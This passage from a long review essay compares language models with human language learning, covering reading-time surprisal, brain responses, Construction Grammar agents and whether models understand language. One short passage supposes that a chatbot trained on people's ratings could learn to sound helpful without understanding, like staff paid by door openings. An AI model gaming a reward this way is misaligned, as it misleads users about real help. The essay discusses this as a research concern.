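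Ziv and colleagues admit that such experiments permit only weak conclusions about why human languages are alike, since the needs of communication and accidents of history also shape languages. They mainly criticize people who accept that a language model is not itself a theory of the human mind but treat its success as support for some theory with less innate grammar than Chomsky's. They argue that these people should state the theory. Usage-based Construction Grammar is an obvious candidate, but the learners it describes also use situations and speakers' intentions, which a model trained only on text lacks. If such a model learns a pattern anyway, that supports the claim that general learning is enough, but a failure may be due to the missing information.

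## Comparing how models and people process sentences

Training a model on less text makes its experience more like a child's but doesn't change its design. The third doubt, about cognitive plausibility, concerns that design. Researchers can test part of this doubt by measuring how long people look at each word in a sentence, how their brains respond, and which sentences they misread, then checking whether a model's predictions match these results.

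### Differences in design

Splitting words by frequency, which Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues illustrate with "uninteresting", affects some languages more than others. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* that one multilingual model's software split English words into an average of 1.4 tokens and Chinese words into 2.4. Researchers who compare models with readers deal with split words simply by adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens to get the surprisal of the whole word.

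Models' memory is harder to reconcile with people's. People soon forget the exact wording of what they read, while a transformer keeps an undimmed representation of every earlier token in its context window, which can hold tens of thousands of words or even millions. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) note that when a text repeats a passage, models predict the second occurrence with near certainty, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. People also get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" and slow down at "ate", but models' probabilities don't accurately predict this slowdown.

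Models and people also differ in how they learn. Oh and Linzen report that models can sometimes memorize a passage after a handful of exposures, far fewer than a person would need, even though gradient descent makes only small corrections.

A speaker starts with something to say and a listener has to work out what it was, whereas a next-token model uses the same calculation to read and write. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write poems about animals, then measured the probabilities of the same words after different requests. Changing the request from writing a poem to rating one changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request to write. The calculation is therefore somewhat sensitive to the model's role, but this is far from the human difference between speaking and listening.

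### Surprisal and reading times

The main tool for comparing models with readers is surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. It holds that the effort of processing a word increases in proportion to its surprisal:

$$\text{difficulty}(w) = a \cdot \left[-\log p(w \mid \text{context})\right] + b$$

Suppose $a$ is 4 milliseconds, an invented figure. In the textbook example, "all" had a surprisal of 0.82 after "So long and thanks for", and "that" had 2.53. Readers should then spend about 7 milliseconds longer on "that" than on "all".

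Researchers measure reading difficulty by tracking people's eye movements or by using self-paced reading, in which each key press reveals the next word. Many studies use data from the Natural Stories Corpus or the Dundee Corpus. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and the Dundee Corpus contains the eye movements of 10 people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

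Long words take more time whether or not they are expected, so researchers fit two statistical models to the reading times. The first uses features such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. The second adds the language model's surprisal. The improvement is the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how well each one accounts for the data:

$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without surprisal}}$$

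A higher $\Delta LL$ means that surprisal explains more of the variation in reading times. The fitting procedure sets $a$ and $b$, so a language model's surprisal values only have to match the pattern of reading times across words, not the number of milliseconds.

Surprisal does well by this standard. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, cite studies in which surprisal predicted reading times in 11 languages and its relationship to reading times was nearly linear across 2.2 million observations in English.

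### Better predictions and a worse fit

In early studies, the models that predicted text best also best matched people's reading times. This relationship reversed when researchers tested larger transformers. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the fit to reading times worsened with every increase in size.

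Larger models also tend to learn more from the same text, so the cause could have been either size or training. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which had trained on the same text in the same order. Using copies saved during training, they found that most of the models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens. At that point, size made no systematic difference to the fit. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse the fit.

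Two billion tokens is roughly 1.5 billion words, or 15 times the upper estimate for a childhood. The peak therefore comes well after a model has encountered as much language as a person does in childhood. Its exact location is uncertain because Oh and Schuler left word frequency out of their statistical model, and they acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

These results count against treating a good fit to reading times as a sign of understanding. The largest Pythia model had the worst fit of the eight, yet it did very well when Scivetti and colleagues tested it on the meaning of "let alone" and similar expressions. The smallest had the best fit but scored close to chance on that test.

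### Why large models fit badly

Most of the mismatch with reading times comes from words that large models predict better than people do. Oh and Schuler found in their first study that readers spent longer on names, nouns and adjectives than the models' surprisal implied, and that this gap was wider for larger models. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traces the trend largely to the rarest words. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" may not know that the next word is "Tupelo", but a model trained on Wikipedia probably predicts it.

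The models' training data might also have included the stories and editorials that the readers were given. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules this out as the main cause of the larger models' worse fit. It tested models trained on text with overlapping passages strictly filtered out, and the larger ones still fitted all five sets of reading times worse.

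Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to models' memory, both of facts and phrases from training and of the text they are processing. They call the evidence for the first explanation preliminary because it is mostly correlational. Researchers have tested the second by experiment, and in several studies a model matched readers better when its access to earlier words was weakened or when it saw only a few recent words.

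If this explanation is right, the poor fit is weaker evidence against the usage-based account than it seems. A person who had memorized Wikipedia would also be a poor predictor of how long an average reader spends on "Tupelo", but might still learn and use grammar in the ordinary way.

### Predictions from inside the model

All of these comparisons used the model's final output. A transformer computes in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the one before. Researchers can convert the vectors at any layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues did this for 21 models and compared the results with 15 sets of human data. The table gives the average improvement in fit, multiplied by 1,000, for three of those sets. In the Maze task, readers choose at each step which of two words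 can continue the sentence. This takes longer than ordinary reading.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Eye movements, ZuCo corpus | 34.8 | 32.0 | 9.8 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

Early layers matched fast responses and later layers matched slow ones. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each model, larger models generally fitted at least as well as smaller ones, except on the Maze times in the table. They conclude that earlier work underestimated the cognitive plausibility of large models.

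Riccio and Maturo point out that this analysis used the best layer for each set of data and measured fit on the same data. This favours large models, which have more layers and so more chances to fit well by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, however, because in many of the larger models about 80 per cent of the inner layers beat the best final-layer score in their family. Another possible explanation is that early layers have not yet made much use of context. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the surprisal from these layers resembled that of a simple program that uses only the previous word. In a further test on 13 languages, larger models still fitted worse in several.

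Riccio and Maturo's own study avoids the problem by testing on data held back from the fitting. They calculated the average depth in the network at which a word's surprisal changes, giving larger changes more weight. Across ten models and eight collections of reading data, among equally surprising words, people spent longer on those with a greater average depth. The effect was small and came mainly from two of the collections. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight as a sample of all the collections they might have used, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

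### What a good fit can establish

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that surprisal theory says nothing testable until someone specifies whose probabilities it is about. For any pattern of difficulty $d$, there is a language model $q$ that matches it:

$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the context, and the sum runs over every possible next word $w'$. For example, if only three words could follow "I bought a", and readers' difficulty were 1 for "book", 2 for "boat" and 3 for "harp", the formula would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.59, as the theory requires. If readers had instead found "book" the hardest, the same formula would have produced a model that matched those difficulties.

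Cotterell thinks researchers avoided this problem for two decades by assuming that the right probabilities are those of text itself. That assumption implies that models that predict text better should also predict reading times better, but the results for large transformers contradict it. Picking whichever model fits best doesn't solve the problem, because researchers would then be using reading times to choose the theory that is supposed to explain them. Cotterell proposes deriving the probabilities from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory. Oh and Linzen's proposal to give models human-like memory would meet this requirement if researchers set the limits from memory experiments and not from reading times.

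The argument is sound, but the earlier findings are still informative. GPT-2 wasn't trained on reading times, so its surprisal might not have predicted them. The fact that it does shows that people tend to find a word unexpected when GPT-2 assigns it low probability.

A match between models and people does not show how either arrives at an expectation. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences for which people had supplied an ending, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The probabilities that GPT-2 and a similar-sized Pythia model gave to people's answers correlated with each other at 0.92. Yet those probabilities changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia. If two transformers can reach nearly the same predictions in different ways, a transformer and a person certainly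 can. Cotterell objects that the paper's wider case against using such models to test surprisal theory would rule out testing any theory of this kind, but that objection does not refute the point about mechanism.

### Sentences that mislead readers

Garden-path sentences force readers to start again, which ordinary prose rarely does. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers take the deer to be what the man hunted until they reach "ran". Models' surprisal also rises at such points, but by much less than it would need to in order to explain how much people slow down. Oh and Linzen suggest that models have enough memory to keep track of several possible structures at once.

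In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. They were right only 28.3 per cent of the time. On sentences like the one about the deer, 13.3 per cent gave the answer scored as correct, which was "no" to whether the man hunted the deer. The sentence doesn't say what he hunted, so "no" is debatable, and this scoring may exaggerate the errors of both people and models.

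GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, scored 46.8 per cent on the four kinds of garden path and 93.7 per cent on the other three. With more reasoning before it answered, it reached 88.9 per cent over all seven kinds. It differed most from people on sentences that strain memory, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Asked questions such as whom the student liked, people were right 32.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 98 per cent. Models with more parameters were closer to people in which kinds of sentence were hardest, although they match human reading times less well than smaller models do.

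A misreading can continue to influence both people and language models after later words have ruled it out. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) cites an experiment in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 29.1 per cent when a comma had prevented the misreading. Ding tested 22 models on sentences in which a noun such as "the deer" first seems to be the object of one verb but turns out to be the subject of another, such as "ran". These sentences made an object more likely in the next sentence, with an effect about three quarters as large as when the noun really was the object. This happens because a transformer computes its vectors for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and never revises them, so later words still draw on the mistaken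 reading. When Ding replaced those vectors in two large models, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Psychologists still disagree about why misreadings continue to influence people, and nothing suggests that the cause is a stored vector that cannot change.

People also use common sense to choose between readings. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this with ambiguous Turkish sentences such as one meaning "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. Common sense favoured the noun in the model's position in half of the 40 sentences and the noun in the bodyguard's position in the other half. The 86 native speakers in the analysis answered a question about who performed the action. For the language models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of two continuations,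 one for each reading. The table shows how often the speakers and the language models chose the noun in the bodyguard's position.

| | When it was less plausible | When it was more plausible | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 90% | 70% | −20 |

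The human effect is large and clear, but the results for the models are much less certain, particularly for Qwen3, which Karakaş tested on only 20 sentences. No model's choices changed by a statistically reliable amount, and Karakaş didn't test the strongest models for Turkish. The study shows that these three models didn't use plausibility as people did on this task, which is a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not".

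### Brain responses

The N400 is a negative voltage, measured by electrodes on the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word. It is larger when the word is unexpected. Guo and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3's surprisal accounted for several of the N400 effects that psychologists had found. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that later layers usually matched the N400 better than early ones, as with the Maze task, although the earliest layers did best in one of their data sets.

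Researchers also compare models and people using brain scans. They train a statistical model to take the vectors that a language model computes for a story and predict brain activity in people who hear the same story. Good scores can be misleading, partly because larger models have longer vectors, which give the statistical model more numbers to predict from. *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models predict brain activity worse than smaller ones once researchers control for vector length. Riccio and Maturo cite evidence that even untrained networks of the same size achieve much of the same accuracy.

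Guo and colleagues compared language models with brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, after reducing every model's vectors to the same length. Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, reached 85 per cent of the best achievable score for English speakers, 70 per cent for French and 50 per cent for Chinese. Baichuan2, a model of the same size and design with about 55 per cent Chinese training text, reached 85 per cent for Chinese, 59 per cent for English and 54 per cent for French. The apparent advantage of English in earlier studies therefore came largely from the training data. Grammatical differences between the languages were also associated with a poorer match, but the study covered only three languages and scanned each group of speakers at a different institution, so it cannot separate the effect of grammar from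 other causes.

Guo and colleagues claim to have found the same information in a model and a brain, but they do not claim to have found the same procedure. They also tested Construction Grammar's prediction that grammatical distance between languages should matter most in brain areas that handle sentence structure, because languages differ more in their constructions than in the ideas they express. It mattered 2.3 times as much in a frontal area associated with syntax as in a temporal area associated with word meaning. They acknowledge that any theory that separates grammar from word meaning would predict the same.

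## Agents that learn language by interacting

Some construction grammarians have built programs, called agents, that learn language in a way they think is closer to how children learn it. The agents exchange words about things they both perceive, and adjust what they know according to whether each exchange succeeds. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) describe two experiments with such agents in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*. They argue that learning from text alone explains several weaknesses of language models, including their need for so much data and their trouble working out what speakers imply.

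### Intention reading and pattern finding

The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes children's ability to learn language to two sets of skills. Intention reading means working out what a speaker is trying to communicate, partly by sharing attention and following gestures such as pointing. Pattern finding means noticing what different experiences have in common and generalizing from it. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Tomasello considers pattern finding necessary for language but not sufficient, because some animals can find patterns but don't use language.

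Beuls and Van Eecke illustrate both skills with a young child whose stuffed bear disappears from sight as a parent says "bear gone". The child knows no words yet, but can guess from the situation that the phrase is about the bear's disappearance, and stores the whole phrase with that meaning. Later a ball disappears and the parent says "ball gone". By comparing the two phrases and situations, the child can work out three constructions: "bear" for the bear, "ball" for the ball, and "X gone", with a slot for whatever has disappeared.

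Pattern finding relied on intention reading here. Without guessing what each phrase meant, the child could have noticed that "gone" recurs but not that it has to do with disappearing. Pattern finding also helps intention reading. When the parent asks for the toy with "gimme bear", a child who knows "bear" only has to work out the rest of the phrase, and can then form "gimme X".

The guesses can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke mention a Flemish two-year-old who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when leaving day care. At home, the child began saying it before going to another room for a few minutes. The child had understood that the phrase was a farewell but not that it referred to the weekend. On the usage-based account, children recover from such mistakes because constructions that work in many situations grow stronger, while those that cause misunderstandings weaken or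 come to be used differently.

### Ten agents without a language

In the simpler of the two experiments, ten agents start with no words or concepts and have to develop a shared vocabulary. Their world consists of computer-generated pictures of geometric objects. Software converts each object into 20 numbers, such as its area, colour values and position. An interaction goes as follows:

1. The software selects a scene with three to ten objects, makes one agent the speaker and another the listener, and tells the speaker which object to refer to.
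2. The speaker utters the word that best distinguishes this object from the others. If no word does, it makes one up, such as "demoxu", and stores the object's numbers as the meaning.
3. The listener points to the object that fits the word best, or signals that it doesn't know the word.
4. The speaker indicates whether the listener was right and points to the correct object. Both agents then update their vocabularies.

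Each word has a score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. Successful use raises the score by 0.1, moves the word's stored meaning towards the object, and slightly lowers the scores of other words that would have worked. Failure lowers the word's score by 0.1.

That meaning consists of a typical value, a spread and a weight for each measurement. The fit between a meaning $c$ and an object $X$ is:

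$$\text{sim}(c, X) = \sum_{i} \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_j \omega_j}\; e^{-|x_i - \mu_i|/\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the object's value on measurement $i$, $\mu_i$ is the typical value for the word, $\sigma_i$ is the spread, and $\omega_i$ is the weight. In another version of the experiment, the agents talked about wines, each described by 11 chemical measurements. One agent's word "zapose" came to depend on sugar alone, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a spread of 1.39. The word's fit is 0.62 for a wine with 13 grams per litre and 0.04 for a wine with 8. To choose a word, the speaker multiplies the difference between the two wines' fits, here 0.58, by the word's score.

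With the geometric objects, agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time after 50,000 interactions and 99.5 per cent after a million. Between those points, the number of words the average agent used fell from about 90 to just over 50, as weaker words fell out of use. On new scenes, agents succeeded more than 99.5 per cent of the time with objects, with wines and with records of card payments. Listeners would have chosen the same word as the speaker in 88 to 94 per cent of cases, so agents sometimes understood words they would not have used.

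### Learning English questions

The other experiment comes closer to grammar. In *Language Acquisition through Intention Reading and Pattern Finding*, Nevens, Doumen and colleagues (2022) paired a tutor agent that already had a grammar of English questions with a learner that had none. The learner had concepts such as "cube", "red" and "large", and six operations, including selecting the objects with some property, counting them and looking up an object's colour. It did not have to interpret a picture, because the software described each object to it in symbols, for example as a large yellow metal cube.

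If the tutor asks "How many blocks are there?" and the learner can't answer, the tutor reveals that the answer is 4. The learner then searches for a sequence of operations that produces 4 in this scene, such as selecting the cubes and counting them, and stores the whole question with that sequence as its meaning. This search is the program's version of intention reading. When "How many spheres are there?" later leads to a similar sequence, the learner compares the two and derives "How many Xs are there?" along with separate entries for "blocks" and "spheres". It also records which words have filled which slots. Once it knows some of the words in a question, it considers only sequences that include their meanings, which makes the search much shorter.

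Many sequences give the right answer by luck. If a scene contains four cubes and four metal objects, the learner may conclude that "blocks" means metal things. It corrects such errors over time by scoring its constructions. A new construction starts at 0.5, gains 0.1 with each success and loses 0.4 with each failure. The learner deletes it at zero, so two early failures are enough to remove it. Each success also lowers the scores of competing constructions by 0.1. General patterns apply to more questions than specific ones, so they win more often, although the program has no built-in bias toward abstraction.

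| Interactions | Successful | Constructions stored |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 78% | 1,048 |
| 25,000 | 99.9% | 492 |
| 250,000 | 100% | 149 |

There were 10,044 different questions, so after 5,000 interactions the learner could have heard at most half of them. Its 78 per cent success rate by then must have come partly from generalizing. The rate settled at 100 per cent only after 200,000 interactions, because some mistaken constructions give a wrong answer only when a particular question is asked about a particular scene. The learner ended with 149 constructions: 33 words, 85 patterns with slots and 31 whole questions.

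### Starting from sensor readings

The learner's ready-made concepts are an obvious weakness of this experiment. Botoko Ekila, Verheyen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions All the Way Up*, removed them by combining the two designs. For the first 5,000 interactions, the tutor says single words such as "red" and the learner has to point to the right object. The learner acquires 15 words this way, each with a meaning made of sensor values. The next 15,000 interactions are questions, first about how many objects of some kind there are, then whether there are any, and finally about their properties.

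To answer a question about an object's colour, the learner has to know that "red" and "purple" are both colours. Nevens and colleagues had built in this knowledge. Botoko Ekila and colleagues' learner instead groups words that fill the same slots. In "How many X Y are there?", for example, "red" and "metal" appear in the first slot, and "cubes" and "spheres" in the second. The resulting groups were colours, materials, sizes, and singular and plural shapes. Language models also learn from the contexts in which words appear. Beuls and Van Eecke accept such learning as part of pattern finding but deny that it is enough by itself.

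By the end, the learner had about 184 constructions and answered 99.65 per cent of questions about new scenes correctly. It had a good deal of help. Its software had already separated the objects and measured their features, and the researchers supplied the basic operations, ordered the lessons and removed all synonyms, which left only 1,935 questions. Both teams also excluded questions about comparison, spatial relations and logical combinations. A system with a hand-written grammar has reached 96 per cent on the full set of questions, so this type of grammar can handle the harder ones, but these agents did not learn to answer them.

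More recent work has brought the method closer to language models. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, gave each agent a small neural network for both speaking and listening, and trained the network after every interaction. A reward makes a successful speaker more likely to reuse its word, while the listener learns to pick the right object and to use the speaker's word for it. The agents developed shared words for colours, faces and everyday scenes, and the method also worked in large populations. Languages whose speakers agreed more about words were easier to learn. Neural networks can therefore learn by interacting as well as by predicting text, but these agents sent one symbol at a time, so the experiment does not concern grammar. For two of the image collections, they also relied on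 a pretrained vision model.

*A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) presents a method intended to learn much larger grammars. The learner gets text already labelled with meanings, so it doesn't have to work them out from a situation.

### Whether text explains the hunger for data

Beuls and Van Eecke argue that a model trained on text has to learn everything about the world from which words occur together, and that this takes hundreds of billions of tokens. A learner that can see what people are talking about can learn about the world more directly. They cite an estimate that people encounter about 60 million tokens by age five and 200 million by age 20, roughly twice the upper estimate that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use. But they call comparing these figures with a model's training data "virtually meaningless",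 because text and situated conversation are such different kinds of input.

Experiments on models trained on a human-scale amount of text support part of this argument. Such models learn much of English grammar, but Scivetti and colleagues found that they fail to learn what "let alone" means. Some larger models trained on far more text succeed. Models therefore appear able to learn this kind of meaning from text, but only slowly, as Beuls and Van Eecke would expect.

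The agents' results don't show that interaction is faster. In the million interactions among ten agents, each agent took part in about 200,000 on average and ended up with some 50 words, whereas a child of 18 to 24 months understands about 300. The comparison is harsh on the agents, since they had to create a language and were already doing well much earlier. But Botoko Ekila and colleagues' learner also had 5,000 lessons for 15 words, from a tutor who used them consistently. Nevens and colleagues say their method needs less data than neural networks that answer questions about pictures, but they did not train such a network for comparison.

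The agents' prior knowledge makes them even harder to compare with children. The learner's six operations can be combined into a very large number of possible meanings, but these operations are the ones the questions require, and the learner can assume that every utterance is a question with a definite answer. A child has to discover what kinds of things people talk about, and after misunderstanding a remark rarely gets an answer to check the interpretation against. The experiments show that the two skills can work together to produce a grammar, but not how much data this would require outside a world of coloured blocks.

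### Whether text explains weak pragmatic reasoning

If a colleague mentions that the lab door was locked when she arrived, a listener can infer that it is usually unlocked, because otherwise she would have had no reason to mention it. Beuls and Van Eecke cite studies in which language models had trouble with inferences like this. They explain this by saying that models learn how words are distributed in text, which may differ from how objects and events are distributed in the world, and that nothing in training shows why a speaker chose to say something.

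The agents don't make such inferences either. Intention reading, as implemented, recovers the meaning of a question but not the tutor's reason for asking it. The experiments include no case like the locked door, so they cannot show that learning by interaction leads to better pragmatic reasoning. Beuls and Van Eecke say only that such reasoning will ultimately need constructions learned for communication.

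The studies Beuls and Van Eecke cite date from 2021 to 2024 and tested models that newer ones now outperform. But a current chatbot that draws the right conclusion about the door won't refute their argument, because many current models also train on images, human preferences and tasks. Beuls and Van Eecke accept that their argument no longer holds if a model's input and goals become sufficiently like a person's. A base model trained only on text would be a fairer test of their explanation.

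They doubt that existing training comes close. No collection of data records the world as fully as a person experiences it, and a reward is only a substitute for successful communication. They compare using such a reward to paying shop staff by how often the front door opens, since the staff might then spend the day opening the door instead of serving customers. A chatbot trained on people's ratings could learn to sound helpful without understanding what someone wants. This is a reason to test such models carefully, but it doesn't show that the training teaches them nothing about speakers' intentions.

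### Words learned through one child's camera

Richer input may help even without a partner to talk to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period and included 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their model learned to match utterances with video frames rather than to predict words. It learned to give similar vectors to an utterance and a frame from the same moment, and dissimilar vectors to those from different moments.

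In the test, the model had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures, so guessing would score 25 per cent. It scored 61.6 per cent on 22 categories in frames from the child's own recordings. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the model must have learned from what was visible when people spoke. CLIP, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, scored 66.7 per cent after training on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions.

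The model did much worse with objects photographed against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent on 64 categories, compared with CLIP's 99.4 per cent. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalize meaningfully. That is plausible for familiar objects in familiar rooms, but CLIP's additional data helped it greatly with the unfamiliar photographs, partly because the data included pictures of that kind.

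The result counts against the claim that children need to read intentions to learn what words mean, since a model that only tracks which words and images occur together learned some word meanings. But relying on association also led the model to confuse "hand" with sand, because people mostly talked about the child's hands while the child was playing in sand. A listener who could tell what the speaker was referring to would be less likely to make this mistake. Vong and colleagues add that the child's own actions, attention and social engagement helped the model indirectly. The child wore the camera on their head and may already have been looking where a parent pointed. The model also learned from still frames, which makes verbs difficult to learn, and it was tested only on matching words to pictures.

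### Dialogue and rewards for small models

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) tried to make a human-scale model more communicative without visual input. They trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, in groups of three consecutive turns. In one example, a child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

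The researchers then tested whether the model chose a child's real reply over one taken from another conversation. It did so about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a model that the BabyLM organizers had trained on their full, more varied collection. On the BLiMP grammar test, it scored only 56 per cent, while the other model scored 72. Vocabulary explains only part of this gap, since the dialogue model also scored 12 points lower on a test restricted to words from children's conversations.

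Next, Padovani and colleagues trained the model further in two ways. Training it to favour 18,000 real replies over random ones raised its score on new dialogues from 64 to 68 per cent. Replies written by a larger language model hardly helped. In the second method, the model produced its own replies and was rewarded for them. The researchers tried four rewards, based on the words a reply shared with a larger model's reply, how similar the two were in meaning, a rating from another model, and the probability the larger model assigned to the reply. None of these improved the model's choice of replies, and neither method consistently improved its grammar.

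Earlier attempts had similar results. In one, a model had to summarize a passage well enough for a second model to answer a question about it. Another rewarded a model for avoiding sentences that would prompt a parent to ask for clarification. That model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its scores on grammar tests hardly changed. A third experiment used a more advanced model as a teacher, and this improved the learner's ability to learn words. Rewards have mostly helped with the skill they target, and have not given small models a better command of grammar.

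Padovani and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study and did not search extensively for the best training settings. Their model also received no scene as input, and its rewards measured how closely its output resembled another language model's or how highly such a model rated it, rather than whether a listener had found the right object or given the right answer. The experiment counts against the idea that dialogue text and a reward are enough, but it does not test the kind of interaction Beuls and Van Eecke propose.

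## What unlikeness to human learners implies about understanding

Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears, they are not built like brains, and most of them learn without a partner to talk to. These differences could support the conclusion that we can learn little about human language from models, or a different one, that models don't understand language.

People who defend the first conclusion like to compare models with vehicles. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, mention two such comparisons: a fish biologist has little to learn from submarines, and a bird biologist has little to learn from jet engines. But submarines do travel underwater and jets do fly, so the same comparisons count against the second conclusion. To reach it, a critic needs an argument like this:

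1. Language models learn and process language very differently from people.
2. Only something that learns or processes language much as people do can understand it.
3. So language models do not understand language.

The three doubts all support the first premise, and none of them gives a reason to accept the second.

A model could also be informative about people without understanding anything. Misra and Mahowald's models learned the pattern in "a beautiful five days" from training data that contained no examples of it. This shows that other English sentences contain evidence for the pattern, whether or not the models understood anything.

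### Constructions as things people do

The best case for the second premise comes from what constructions are used for. In *Is construction grammar cognitive?*, Silvennoinen (2023) discusses a recorded conversation in which Jen says she has heard that Ivy is working tomorrow. Ivy confirms it, and Jen says "Oh". Jen already knew this, so with "oh" she is presenting Ivy's answer as news, for whatever reason, rather than reporting that she has just learned something.

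Other constructions also have social functions. Goldberg describes a "gossip construction", as in "It was stupid of me", which speakers use to judge people by their actions. She also discusses phrases that take the place of a single word, as in "a don't-mess-with-me driver". Survey respondents thought sentences with such phrases implied more shared background between speaker and listener than paraphrases did, and found them wittier.

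A construction pairs a form with a function, so someone who doesn't know the function doesn't know the construction. If the function is something people do with one another, knowing it may require being able to do it. A program that has never shared attention or experiences with anyone would then lack part of the construction. Construction grammarians should find this argument attractive, because many of them follow Tomasello in seeing words and constructions as conventions for directing other people's attention.

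However, the argument supports a narrower requirement than the second premise. It implies that a learner has to take part in conversation, but not that it must hear a particular number of words or forget what it reads at a human rate. It also applies to some constructions more than others. "The X-er, the Y-er" links two quantities, and understanding it doesn't seem to require any relationship with the speaker. And a system can know what a construction does without having a use for it. In March 2023, Goldberg asked GPT-4 what "I'm officially 'slows down at all of the yellow traffic lights' years old" meant, and it recognized the humour. Explaining a joke is different from sharing one, but it requires knowing that the phrase is a joke.

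### Different routes to the same ability

In their handbook chapter, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues reject the second premise. They say we know too little about the human mind, and that cognitive plausibility "is not a prerequisite for language generation and understanding". Models may be moving towards an efficient way of processing language that is quite unlike ours. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* similarly argues that models need to understand constructions because constructions are part of the language they have to predict, but that they don't need to "think" in terms of them just because people do.

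The chapter states its position without arguing for it, but arguments exist. One is that people acquire the same knowledge through very different experiences. Ambridge and Blything point out that blind children learn what "see" means, and that they themselves know what "abdicate" means although no British monarch has abdicated in their lifetime. In both cases, people must have learned a good deal from how others use the word in sentences.

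Blind children have human brains and human company, so the examples refute only a strict version of the premise, on which every learner needs the same experience. A defender of a weaker version has to say which resemblances to people matter. If they are the ones a learner needs to use or interpret sentences correctly, we can test for that ability directly and don't need to look for the resemblances. Searle would not accept any test of behaviour, but his argument would apply equally to a program that had learned from 10 million words of conversation.

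Because models are unlike human learners, a model has to pass a wider range of tests than a person before we can draw the same conclusion about what it understands. When a child passes a vocabulary test, we assume that the child can also do many things that weren't on the test, because other children who passed could do them. We can't assume this about a model. GPT-4o, for example, did about as well as people on familiar constructions, but scored only 58 per cent on sentences that merely looked like them.

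### Whose knowledge Construction Grammar describes

Anyone who demands that models process language as humans do also assumes that Construction Grammar can describe human processing. Silvennoinen doubts this. A frequent pattern can count as a construction even if it is predictable, so researchers count patterns in large collections of text, written by thousands of people, and draw conclusions about what is in a speaker's mind.

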